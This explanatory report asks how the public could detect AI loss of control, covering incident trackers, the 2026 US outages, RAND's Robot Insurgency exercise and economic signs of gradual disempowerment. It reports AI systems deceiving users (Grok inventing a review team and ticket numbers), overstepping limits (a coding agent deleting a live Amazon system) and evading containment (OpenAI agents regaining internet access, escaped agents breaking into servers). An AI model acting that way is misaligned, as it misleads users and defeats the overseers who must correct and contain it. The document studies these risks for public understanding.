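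The OECD's monitor is faster once a story exists, but it counts whatever the press has written about as a single incident. It recorded the Observatory's entire July count of more than 300 cases as one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The entry's automatic explanation refers to "injury to persons via cyberattacks", although Eastern Eye reports that most of the Observatory's cases did no significant harm. The monitor's entry on Yue, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), uses "rogue" in the title and "malfunction" in the text.

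Collecting posts from X could in principle reveal an incident within minutes, but the Observatory published its July total four weeks after the month ended. A citizen who wants to know today whether other people's agents are doing the same strange thing would do better to search X directly, but would have to judge the screenshots without any scoring.

### Cases that nobody posts

The method works only if a user notices something, recognises that it matters and is free to say so. When a company uses a model only internally, the model's users are employees with confidentiality agreements. An agent that had escaped onto other people's servers would have no user. The Institute for Security and Technology based its assessment of the summer break-ins on reports from Hugging Face, the AI companies and AISI, none of which the Observatory's search would have found.

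Successful deception is also missing from the data. In one case, Grok told a user for months that it was passing the user's suggested edits to a review team at xAI, and gave ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours. No such team existed. The case was recorded because the user eventually challenged the chatbot, whereas a more trusting user might still believe it. Because the Observatory counts deceptions that failed, its count could fall if AI systems became either better at deceiving people or more honest. Either change could explain the fall between March and June, as could users losing interest in posting.

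Harm spread thinly across society would not show up in user reports either. If an assistant nudged millions of people slightly towards one opinion or one supplier, no single conversation would look strange enough to screenshot. And if people handed more and more decisions to AI because it decided well, the scoring model would find no misbehaviour, since the AI would be doing exactly what its users had asked.

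## Outages and attacks whose cause is unknown

People who never use an AI agent will still notice when their bank card stops working or their flight can't leave. Americans had both problems within a few days in November 2026, and many blamed AI.

Microsoft's email and office software failed on Thursday 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. By the following Tuesday, disruptions had also hit JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network. People online "immediately pointed fingers toward an AI agent doomsday", according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

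### Why a failure reveals little about its cause

The organisations gave ordinary and mostly separate explanations. Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed an old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. Officials traced the flight halt to a router installation in Arkansas, according to The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). The NSA's trouble came from maintenance. Customers could not have told these causes apart, because a bug, an overload and an attack can all produce the same error message.

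Failures also spread, so people may be affected by a fault that began far from the systems they use. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer whom Walker interviewed, compares this spread to a broken traffic light that sends drivers into the surrounding streets until the whole area is jammed.

Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in one week, its highest weekly total in a year. But the week was less unusual than it looked, since the past 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

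AI probably did play a part, though not the one rumoured. AI models had been finding security flaws so quickly that organisations were rushing to install fixes, and some of the fixes broke things. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) explains this, but readers who saw only the headline could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. This was not loss of control, because people had chosen to install the fixes and could undo them.

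Official reassurances also needed careful reading. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin first suggested on television that AI might be responsible, then told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that adversaries had not hacked the systems (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). An AI system that nobody controls would not be a foreign adversary, so Mullin's statement does not rule one out. The FBI's deputy director came closer to doing so by saying that agents had found no malicious cyber activity in any of the incidents.

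An escaped AI might avoid causing outages, because it would itself need electricity, networks and working payment systems. A month without outages is therefore not evidence that AI systems are under control. Outages could still happen by accident, as when OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal server in July, or during an open struggle for control.

### Amazon's disputed outage

The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 a coding agent deleted and rebuilt a live system at Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Amazon's own agent, Kiro, make the changes.

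Amazon disputes this account. It publicly blamed misconfigured access controls, "not AI", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called AI's involvement a coincidence, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

Amazon explains why the agent was able to make such a drastic change but does not deny that the agent made it, so the two accounts conflict less than the argument suggests. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon now requires. Better access controls would probably have prevented the outage, but "not AI" is too strong if the agent chose to delete the system.

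The outage was also smaller than Bollinger and colleagues' description of an agent rebuilding "the production environment" suggests. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool for examining cloud bills, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* places that region in mainland China. Customers there could have seen that their cost charts were unavailable, while their websites and databases kept running. Amazon says it received no enquiries about the outage. Reuters carried the company's confirmation on 20 February 2026, about two months after the outage, and only after insiders had spoken to a newspaper.

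In October 2025 a much larger Amazon outage had lasted 15 hours and taken many apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. The public noticed that outage but missed the one involving an AI agent. Amazon traced the October outage to a bug in conventional software that manages internet addresses.

### Five months to explain a few minutes

Investigators can struggle to explain an automated failure even when they have the legal power to demand records. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Anyone with a market data feed could watch the Dow Jones index drop nearly 1,000 points and some shares briefly sell for a penny.

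The two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) 12 days later. The report lists six working hypotheses. Staff had found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a typing error, but could not completely rule them out.

Their final report came out on 1 October, 148 days after the crash. It described how a large investor had used a program to sell futures contracts, which are bets on the later price of a group of shares. The program sold 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion. *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (Rooney, 2010) reported that the program increased its selling when trading volume rose. The turmoil it helped to create therefore made it sell faster. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner,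 nevertheless concluded that there was "no one culprit".

The investigators had probably known about this seller since May. Their first report mentions a trader who only sold from about 2:32 to 2:51 that afternoon and who accounted for about 9% of trading. They didn't establish how that selling had set off the rest of the crash until autumn. The explanation changed again in April 2015, when the CFTC (2015) accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with huge sell orders that he meant to cancel.

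The flash crash was not loss of control in the narrow sense, since people could switch the programs off, but its remedies came before the explanation. Prices rebounded just after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading. In June, more than three months before the final report, the SEC approved rules that halt trading in a share when its price moves 10% within five minutes. Such a pause can work whether the cause is a person, a faulty program or an attack.

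### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A pause is useful because it does not depend on who is to blame, but many responses to an attack do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes how people at RAND dealt with this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. The team ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each two-hour run was designed for 10 to 16 participants, who played the senior officials advising the US president. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

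In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

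The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

- **China:** They would treat the attack as an act of war and act quickly to deter or forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** They would build a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **An uncontrolled AI:** They would cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

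A government that wrongly blamed China for an AI's attack could lose the partner it needed most, because it can't easily mobilise against China while asking China for help.

The exercise shows why attribution matters, but not how long it would take, because the organisers supplied the answer after a fictional week. The participants doubted that the government had the means to find the answer quickly, and noted that it would need information from the owners of the affected networks. In the real attack on Hugging Face, the victim soon recognised that the attacker was an AI but did not know whose it was.

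In three exercises about criminals using a powerful AI model for cyberattacks, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis. As a result, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, according to Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

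Citizens would have less information than any of these players, who had intelligence briefings and experts to question. In the first days, citizens should give little weight to a confident explanation without evidence, even from an official. Acting on a guess could also do damage. In two of RAND's runs, some participants suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous machines, while others objected that people could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. If the cause were a faulty update, civilians would be destroying repairable machines.

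The participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Households have simpler options, such as keeping enough canned food, bottled water and cash for three days of disruption, as the British government has urged (Ma, 2026, *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages*). Those supplies are useful in a flood or a power cut as well as a cyberattack.

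### What two unusual signs add up to

A made-up example shows how much an unusual feature of an outage should change someone's mind about its cause. Suppose uncontrolled AI causes 1 in every 10,000 outages, and ordinary problems cause the other 9,999.

Now suppose that some feature appears in every outage caused by uncontrolled AI but in only 1% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 100. About 100 ordinary outages will have the feature, along with the one caused by AI, so the probability that AI caused any particular one of them is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

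A second feature appears in every AI-caused outage and in 5% of the others, a ratio of 20. Only about five of the 100 ordinary outages will have this feature as well. The probability is now about 1 in 6, or 17%. The same calculation in odds is:

(1 / 9,999) × 100 × 20 ≈ 0.2, or odds of about 1 to 5

The last step works only if the two features are independent, so that the second is no more common among ordinary outages with the first than among those without it. Suppose the features are simultaneous failures and slow repair. Overload can cause both, because it spreads from one service to the next and then swamps the servers as they restart. If half of the ordinary outages with the first feature also had the second, about 50 ordinary outages would remain, and the probability would be only 2%. If all of them had it, the second feature would not raise the probability.

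The starting figure matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. Given the same two independent signs, someone who assumes that uncontrolled AI causes 1 outage in 1,000 would reach a final probability of about 67%, while someone who assumes 1 in 100,000 would reach about 2%.

### The cost of false alarms

Even with both signs, five out of six alarms in the example would be false. That may be acceptable if the response does little harm. Roughly, acting on a 17% chance is worthwhile if the action would prevent at least six times as much harm as it causes. At 1%, it would have to prevent about 100 times as much. Storing a few bottles of water easily passes this test, but shutting down a region's power grid might not. RAND's participants wanted to know much more about the side effects of emergency measures before recommending them.

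The alarm of November 2026 did modest harm. *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that more customers were stocking up on emergency supplies at Costco and Walmart, and that generators were selling out on Costco's website. Ma reports that one official at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief, withdrew extra cash, and that former classmates asked another official whether to prepare for an emergency. If millions of people withdrew extra cash, a false alarm could cause a real shortage.

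False alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings. Someone who bought a generator because of a rumour about AI may ignore the next warning, even if it has better evidence. Officials can do similar damage by suggesting a dramatic cause before checking it, or by ruling one out too soon.

### Features that would be informative

A few features would justify more suspicion than an outage alone, but each also has ordinary causes. The table lists the main ordinary causes and what would make each feature stronger evidence of uncontrolled AI.

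| Feature | Ordinary causes that share it | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Seemingly unrelated systems fail together | Shared supplier, faulty update, coordinated human attack | Investigators find no shared software, supplier or network |
| Repairs do not last | Overload during restart, human intruder who still has access | The disruption changes after each repair |
| Rival countries all suffer | Faulty update, malware that spreads by itself | Rival governments independently find the same AI agents |
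| Nobody demands money or claims responsibility | Accident, secret attack by a state | Little; this is weak evidence |
| An operator can't stop an AI system it has identified | Stolen administrator password, poor emergency procedures | Other organisations also try to stop it and fail |

Simultaneous failures are the easiest of these to see but also the easiest to misread, because customers seldom know which suppliers two companies share. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. The failures of November 2026 were spread over several days, so they are weaker evidence of a single attacker than simultaneous failures would be. The rush to install security fixes could explain why several came so close together.

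An outage that resists repair is a stronger sign of AI loss of control if the disruption adapts to the fixes. A server that crashes again under the same load probably has an ordinary fault. It is more suspicious if engineers block one route and the intruder finds another, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they got back onto the internet a day after their tests resumed. However, skilled human attackers also do this. Outsiders can see that a service is still down, but usually only the engineers know whether something is actively countering their repairs.

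An attack that damages rival countries may still have come from one of them, because malware can spread further than its makers intended. NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, started in Ukraine in 2017 and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

An operator's failure to stop an identified AI system would be the strongest evidence in the table, but it is also the hardest for citizens to check for themselves. Bollinger and colleagues concluded that no one can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone. During an outage, citizens would have to rely on the operator to admit that it had tried to shut the system down and failed.

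## Jobs, wages and other economic signs of gradual disempowerment

In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence over the economy as organisations replace them with AI that is cheaper or better. This could happen without an outage, an attack or a failed shutdown, and most of the organisations would be acting legally and openly. The signs would appear in official statistics on pay, jobs and growth, which anyone can look up. But ordinary automation, with people still fully in charge, would move many of those statistics in the same direction.

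### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people, since companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

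Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which people can reliably buy because farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay, and because customers have money, mostly from their own work. If AI did the work instead, the money would by default go elsewhere. People would also have less deliberate influence, since a strike hardly threatens a company that can replace the strikers with software. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to shape laws and public opinion. They think people could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

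The first half of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a similar decline. AI becomes very good at achieving goals that people can measure, and society drifts away from goals that are harder to measure. Reported crime might fall without any drop in actual crime, or people's wealth might grow on paper while their control over resources shrinks. This decline depends on AI pursuing poor measures of what people want, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without that fault. If Christiano is right, AI may make the statistics that citizens would check for warning signs look better than the conditions they are meant to measure.

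### Whether people could keep power without jobs

People who lose their jobs may still own property, vote and have the protection of the law. Retired people do little paid work, yet businesses want them as customers and politicians want their votes. Norway's government gets a large income from oil and invests it for its citizens, and the country has remained democratic.

Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this argument. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous through investments, government payments or a universal basic income, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. Pay could even rise. If output per worker grew tenfold while workers' share of income fell from 55% to 10%, average pay would go from 0.55 to 1 times the original output per worker, a rise of about 80%. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials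 until many can't afford basic needs, even though the economy looks rich.

They also point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights even while they depended on their people, so they expect less restraint once that dependence ends. Retired people and Norwegians live in countries that still run on human work, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so neither case settles how governments would act without that dependence. Both cases do show that people can keep income and influence without earning wages, so a falling need for workers would not automatically disempower anyone.

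If AI systems are loyal, people could also use them to defend their interests, for example by asking them to watch for a loss of influence and suggest remedies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human oversight could keep up with so much AI labour, and they expect companies that insist on it to lose out to competitors. But loyal AI systems could help with the oversight and help governments negotiate limits that apply to every company. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would coordinate in time.

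Another objection is that earlier machines created new work as they took over old tasks. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator still needed someone to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly make that decision too. They may be right about the long run, but people would keep much of their bargaining power as long as there was valuable work that AI could not do.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The assumption is doubtful because AI companies need revenue, and much of it comes from people with wages or from businesses that sell to them. If millions of people lost their incomes, sales would fall and voters would probably demand restrictions. People's loss of power would then be less smooth and easier to notice, though they might already have lost some of the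 leverage they needed to respond.

### The economic chain

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single defining event. Citizens would have to look for a sequence of changes, each of which might seem harmless.

In the economy, gradual disempowerment starts when AI takes over work. Companies adopt AI because their rivals do, because they can copy it cheaply, and because they don't have to pay minimum wages or social security contributions for it. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it can do so. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It would show up as fewer trainee jobs and fewer students in some subjects, possibly well before any mass layoffs.

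Wages then make up a smaller share of national income, and a larger share goes to the owners of the machines. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. If households earn a smaller share of income, more of the spending comes from companies buying machines, electricity and land.

This shift may have begun, but it is still small. Fortune (2026) reported in September that US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, had reached a pace of $450 billion a year, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. That is still only 1.4% of an economy of about $33 trillion.

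Finally, companies respond less to ordinary people because other customers pay more. Citizens might notice that goods requiring a lot of energy or land become expensive or hard to find, while entertainment made by AI is cheap and plentiful. No official statistic measures this responsiveness directly, so most attention goes to the earlier steps in the process.

### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work, including benefits:

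labour share = total pay / national income

If a country earns $100 and workers receive $55, the labour share is 55%. The rest goes mainly to profits, rent, interest and certain taxes. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes the labour share as a barometer of whether labour or capital has the upper hand.

The US government publishes two versions of the labor share. One divides pay in businesses other than farms by the value of their output. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, and the series goes back to 1947. In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a fall of about 0.9 percentage points, according to the BLS series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

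The other version divides employees' pay by gross domestic income, which is all the income the economy earns from production. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026. The United States is on course for its first year below half since records began in 1929. In February, Fortune (2026) gave 51.4% for the third quarter of 2025 and 58% for 1980. On these figures, the share fell by 1.8 points in a year, about twice the fall in the business version, though the government may since have revised the 2025 figure.

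Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the US labour share had been "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century. They used a different data source, but that description doesn't fit either of these series. The decline also began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Popular Information puts the business labour share at 63.9% in early 2000 and 10.2 points lower by early 2026, an average fall of 0.39 points a year. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation among the older causes. The recent fall is faster, which is consistent with a growing effect from AI, but also with employers regaining the bargaining power they lost during the pandemic's labour shortages.

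*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) argues that a falling labour share does not mean shareholders are taking the difference. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%. Rental income, which includes the estimated rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes, grew by 92%, and taxes on production and imports by 87%. After-tax profits grew by 113%, but dividends and interest payments by only 52%. Companies kept most of the extra profit, and these retained earnings grew by 168%.

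Long is right that some of the money went to homeowners and the government, but retained profits still belong to shareholders, so counting only dividends understates their gain. Retained profits also matter for gradual disempowerment because company managers, rather than households, decide how to spend them. When a company spends its profits on AI data centres, it shifts demand in the direction the theory predicts, even if the investment is sensible and people later benefit.

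A falling labour share does not have to make workers poorer. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Combined with the 1.6% fall in the labour share, this implies that hourly pay rose by about 0.5% relative to the prices of what businesses sell (1.021 × 0.984 ≈ 1.005), or roughly a quarter of the productivity gain.

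### What has happened to jobs

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, employment should have fallen in the occupations whose work it does best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

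The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026) reports that the gap was about 15% in July 2025 and attributes it mainly to companies hiring fewer young people. A company that used to recruit five beginners might now recruit three. AI has taken over the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets that beginners used to learn from, so the companies may later run short of experienced staff.

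The same article lists several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in these payroll records than in some national surveys. Higher interest rates, which discourage hiring, are another possible cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), reply that rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

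Government survey data show less of an effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment from June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. The graduates' unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, for instance because they had stopped searching, raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

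The two results can both be true. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a shop manager instead widens the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, but isn't unemployed. A survey also covers far fewer young graduates than a payroll company's records do, so it could miss a small effect. The studies suggest that AI may be making some entry-level jobs harder to get without yet leaving many more graduates out of work.

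Few workers report losing a job to AI. In the summer of 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited it with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). This is evidence against mass layoffs, but the survey misses jobs that companies decided not to advertise, because applicants never learn about them. An ordinary person can follow the hiring trend more easily on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks employment by age and exposure to AI.

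None of these figures shows a general loss of influence. Young people in a few occupations have less bargaining power than before, but employers still need their older colleagues. If experienced workers were affected too, and displaced workers found no comparable jobs elsewhere, that would be much stronger evidence that companies need people less.

### How long a trend takes to show

A real trend can hide in noisy data for years. Suppose the labour share falls by 0.5 percentage points a year, while unrelated influences push each annual figure up or down by a typical 0.7 points, independently of the other years. A straight line fitted through the figures gives an estimate of the trend. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in that estimate, is

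standard error = 0.7 / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

where n is the number of annual figures. By a common rule of thumb, a trend deserves attention when it is more than two standard errors from zero.

| Annual figures | Standard error (points a year) | True fall divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 3.0 |

Detecting the fall therefore takes about five annual figures. If the fall began in January 2026, the fifth figure, for 2030, would come out in early 2031. Even then, the random influences could hide it. The estimated trend has about a 60% chance of passing the test with five figures and about 84% with six.

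The US labour share was already falling by 0.39 points a year, so anyone who wants to know whether AI has made a difference has to compare the new trend with the old one. In this example the two differ by only about 0.11 points a year, and the same formula then requires 13 figures, even if the old trend is known exactly. If the share instead kept falling by 0.9 points a year, as the business version did in the year to autumn 2026, five figures would again be enough.

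Revisions make a borderline result less reliable. The labour share for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1% in the government's early estimate, as reported by Indeed Hiring Lab, and 53.7% after the June revision (Quartz, 2026). That 0.4-point change is almost as large as a full year of the assumed trend. If the government revised the last of five annual figures upwards by that much, the estimated fall would shrink from 0.50 to 0.42 points a year. It would then be only 1.9 standard errors from zero, and the trend would no longer pass the test.

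Business cycles are a bigger problem because their effects carry over from one year to the next. Profits usually fall faster than pay in a recession, which raises the labour share, and then recover faster, which lowers it. A recovery that lowered the share by two points over four years would look the same as the assumed trend, even if AI played no part. More figures from the same recovery would not help an observer tell the two apart. The observer might have to wait for a whole cycle, or compare industries that use AI heavily with others at the same stage of the cycle.

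### Explosive growth

Widespread automation should eventually make the economy grow much faster, because companies can copy AI workers far more quickly than people can raise and train new ones. The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an economic singularity, meaning growth that keeps accelerating, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which first circulated in 2015. The tests included whether productivity growth was speeding up, whether owners of capital were getting a larger share of income, and whether information technology made up more of the capital stock. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

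The evidence in 2026 is still mixed. Workers' share of income has fallen, so capital's share has risen. But neither productivity nor GDP data suggests explosive growth. Quartz reports that productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of just 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

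GDP can leave out some of AI's effects on work. When a US company imports a server, the purchase is added to GDP as investment and the same amount is subtracted as an import, so the immediate net effect is zero, even though the server can do work that people used to do. Slow growth is therefore some reassurance that AI has not transformed the whole economy, but it is weak evidence about any particular industry.

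Fast growth would not show that citizens had lost influence either. Nordhaus's tests measure how machines affect production, and a country could pass all of them while its citizens owned the machines and voted on how to share the income. Kulveit and colleagues also expect strong growth in the milder form of disempowerment, where prosperity hides the shift in power. Observers would have to combine the tests with evidence about who receives the extra output and who decides what to produce.

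### Real interest rates

Financial markets might give an earlier warning, because investors act on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if markets expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, would be much higher. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard model gives

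r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's preference for having things sooner, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ measures how strongly people want to even out consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% lifts the real rate from 3% to 11%.

Expecting a disaster also raises real interest rates, because people save less when they may not live to enjoy their savings. A very high rate could mean that investors expect abundance, catastrophe or some of each. Anyone can check real rates daily from the prices of inflation-protected government bonds, but government borrowing, central bank policy and heavy investment in data centres can also raise them.

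Interest rates are particularly poor evidence of gradual disempowerment because they reflect the expectations of people with money to invest. If a small group expected to own most of the machines, its members might foresee rapid growth in their own consumption while everyone else's stagnated, and the rate would not show who stood to gain. Low rates would be modest evidence that investors don't expect a rapid transformation, but investors could be wrong, and a slow loss of human influence might never move rates much.

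### Electricity and memory chips

AI's use of electricity and memory chips is a fairly direct measure of how much AI is running. It is also relevant to absolute disempowerment, which involves AI outbidding people for physical resources. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Data centres can strain a local grid at that level, but they are nowhere near displacing people from the world's energy supply.

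Prices are more informative than the quantity of resources AI uses, since aluminium smelters also use enormous amounts of power without threatening anyone's control of the economy. If memory chip makers can earn more from data centres, people pay more for phones and computers, and some may go without. But every boom raises the prices of scarce materials, and high prices normally encourage manufacturers to build more factories. A shortage that lasted for many years despite new supply would be more worrying.

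Who gets electricity first in a shortage is a better test of human control than how much AI uses. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new users such as data centres to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. If the grid operator invokes such a rule and the data centres comply, people still control the allocation. If governments repeatedly tried to put homes first and failed, that would suggest they were losing control, even if AI used no more power than before.

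### Rapid automation or lost influence

A falling labour share is likely whether people keep control of automation or lose it, so it is little evidence of either. It also doesn't show whether power is moving to a few rich people or to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the debate concerns the first possibility, but worry that people would in effect hand a great deal of power to the systems. An unemployed worker might experience both in the same way. The difference is whether the systems' owners can still change course, which outsiders can judge only when somebody tries.

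The table pairs each measure with evidence that would point more specifically to lost influence. The signs in the right-hand column are inferred from the theory, and nobody has tested them.

| Measure | Effect of automation with people in charge | Stronger sign of lost influence |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Falls as owners of machines earn more | Households' income from all sources, including investments and benefits, keeps shrinking as a share of the total |
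| Entry-level jobs | Fall in some occupations while others grow | Strikes stop winning concessions in most industries |
| Growth | Rises, along with what people can buy | Output grows for years while people's consumption falls |
| Real interest rates | Rise with expected growth | None; rates do not show who benefits |
| Electricity and chips | Use and prices rise until supply catches up | Governments try to give people priority and fail |

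Statisticians could already track household income from all sources, which would answer part of Long's objection to the labour share. Long reports a figure close to this, the combined income of households and government, which grew by 72% between early 2015 and early 2026, slightly faster than wages but much more slowly than after-tax profits. However, this total includes taxes, which give people more influence only if they can still decide how the government spends them.

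## Signs in media, personal reliance on AI and government

Even if their work matters less to the economy, people could still protect their interests by arguing in public, making up their own minds and voting. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this influence too, but that influence is harder to track than wages or jobs. Researchers have begun to count AI-written web pages and study what people ask chatbots to decide, but no well-known statistic measures how much of a government's work people still control.

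### How much of the web AI writes

AI could reduce people's influence over culture by writing more of what they read and choosing more of what reaches them. Later models are also trained on AI-written text, so one model's tendencies can pass to the next without anyone deciding they should.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the last collection contained text that AI had written or revised. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

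Other counts give very different figures. For the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and found significant signs of AI writing in 10%. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's methodology. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only new English articles and classes half of them as mainly AI-written.

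| What the study counted | Share with AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| The same, published after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| New English articles, early 2026 (mainly AI-written) | 50% | Graphite |

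The 33% and 10% figures are hard to reconcile because both studies used the same archive and relied heavily on the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and corrected for AI text that their detectors missed, which probably explains much of the gap.

Graphite's figure for new articles has been flat since early 2025, while the share for the whole web is rising faster than before. If AI wrote half of all new articles every year, its share of all existing articles would rise towards half, but ever more slowly. The acceleration therefore probably comes from other kinds of page. Visokay and colleagues trace almost four fifths of the growth to the sites with the fewest links from well-linked sites. These include the sites of small businesses and local clubs, and the people who run them lose little influence over culture when they use a chatbot for tasks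 such as polishing a price list.

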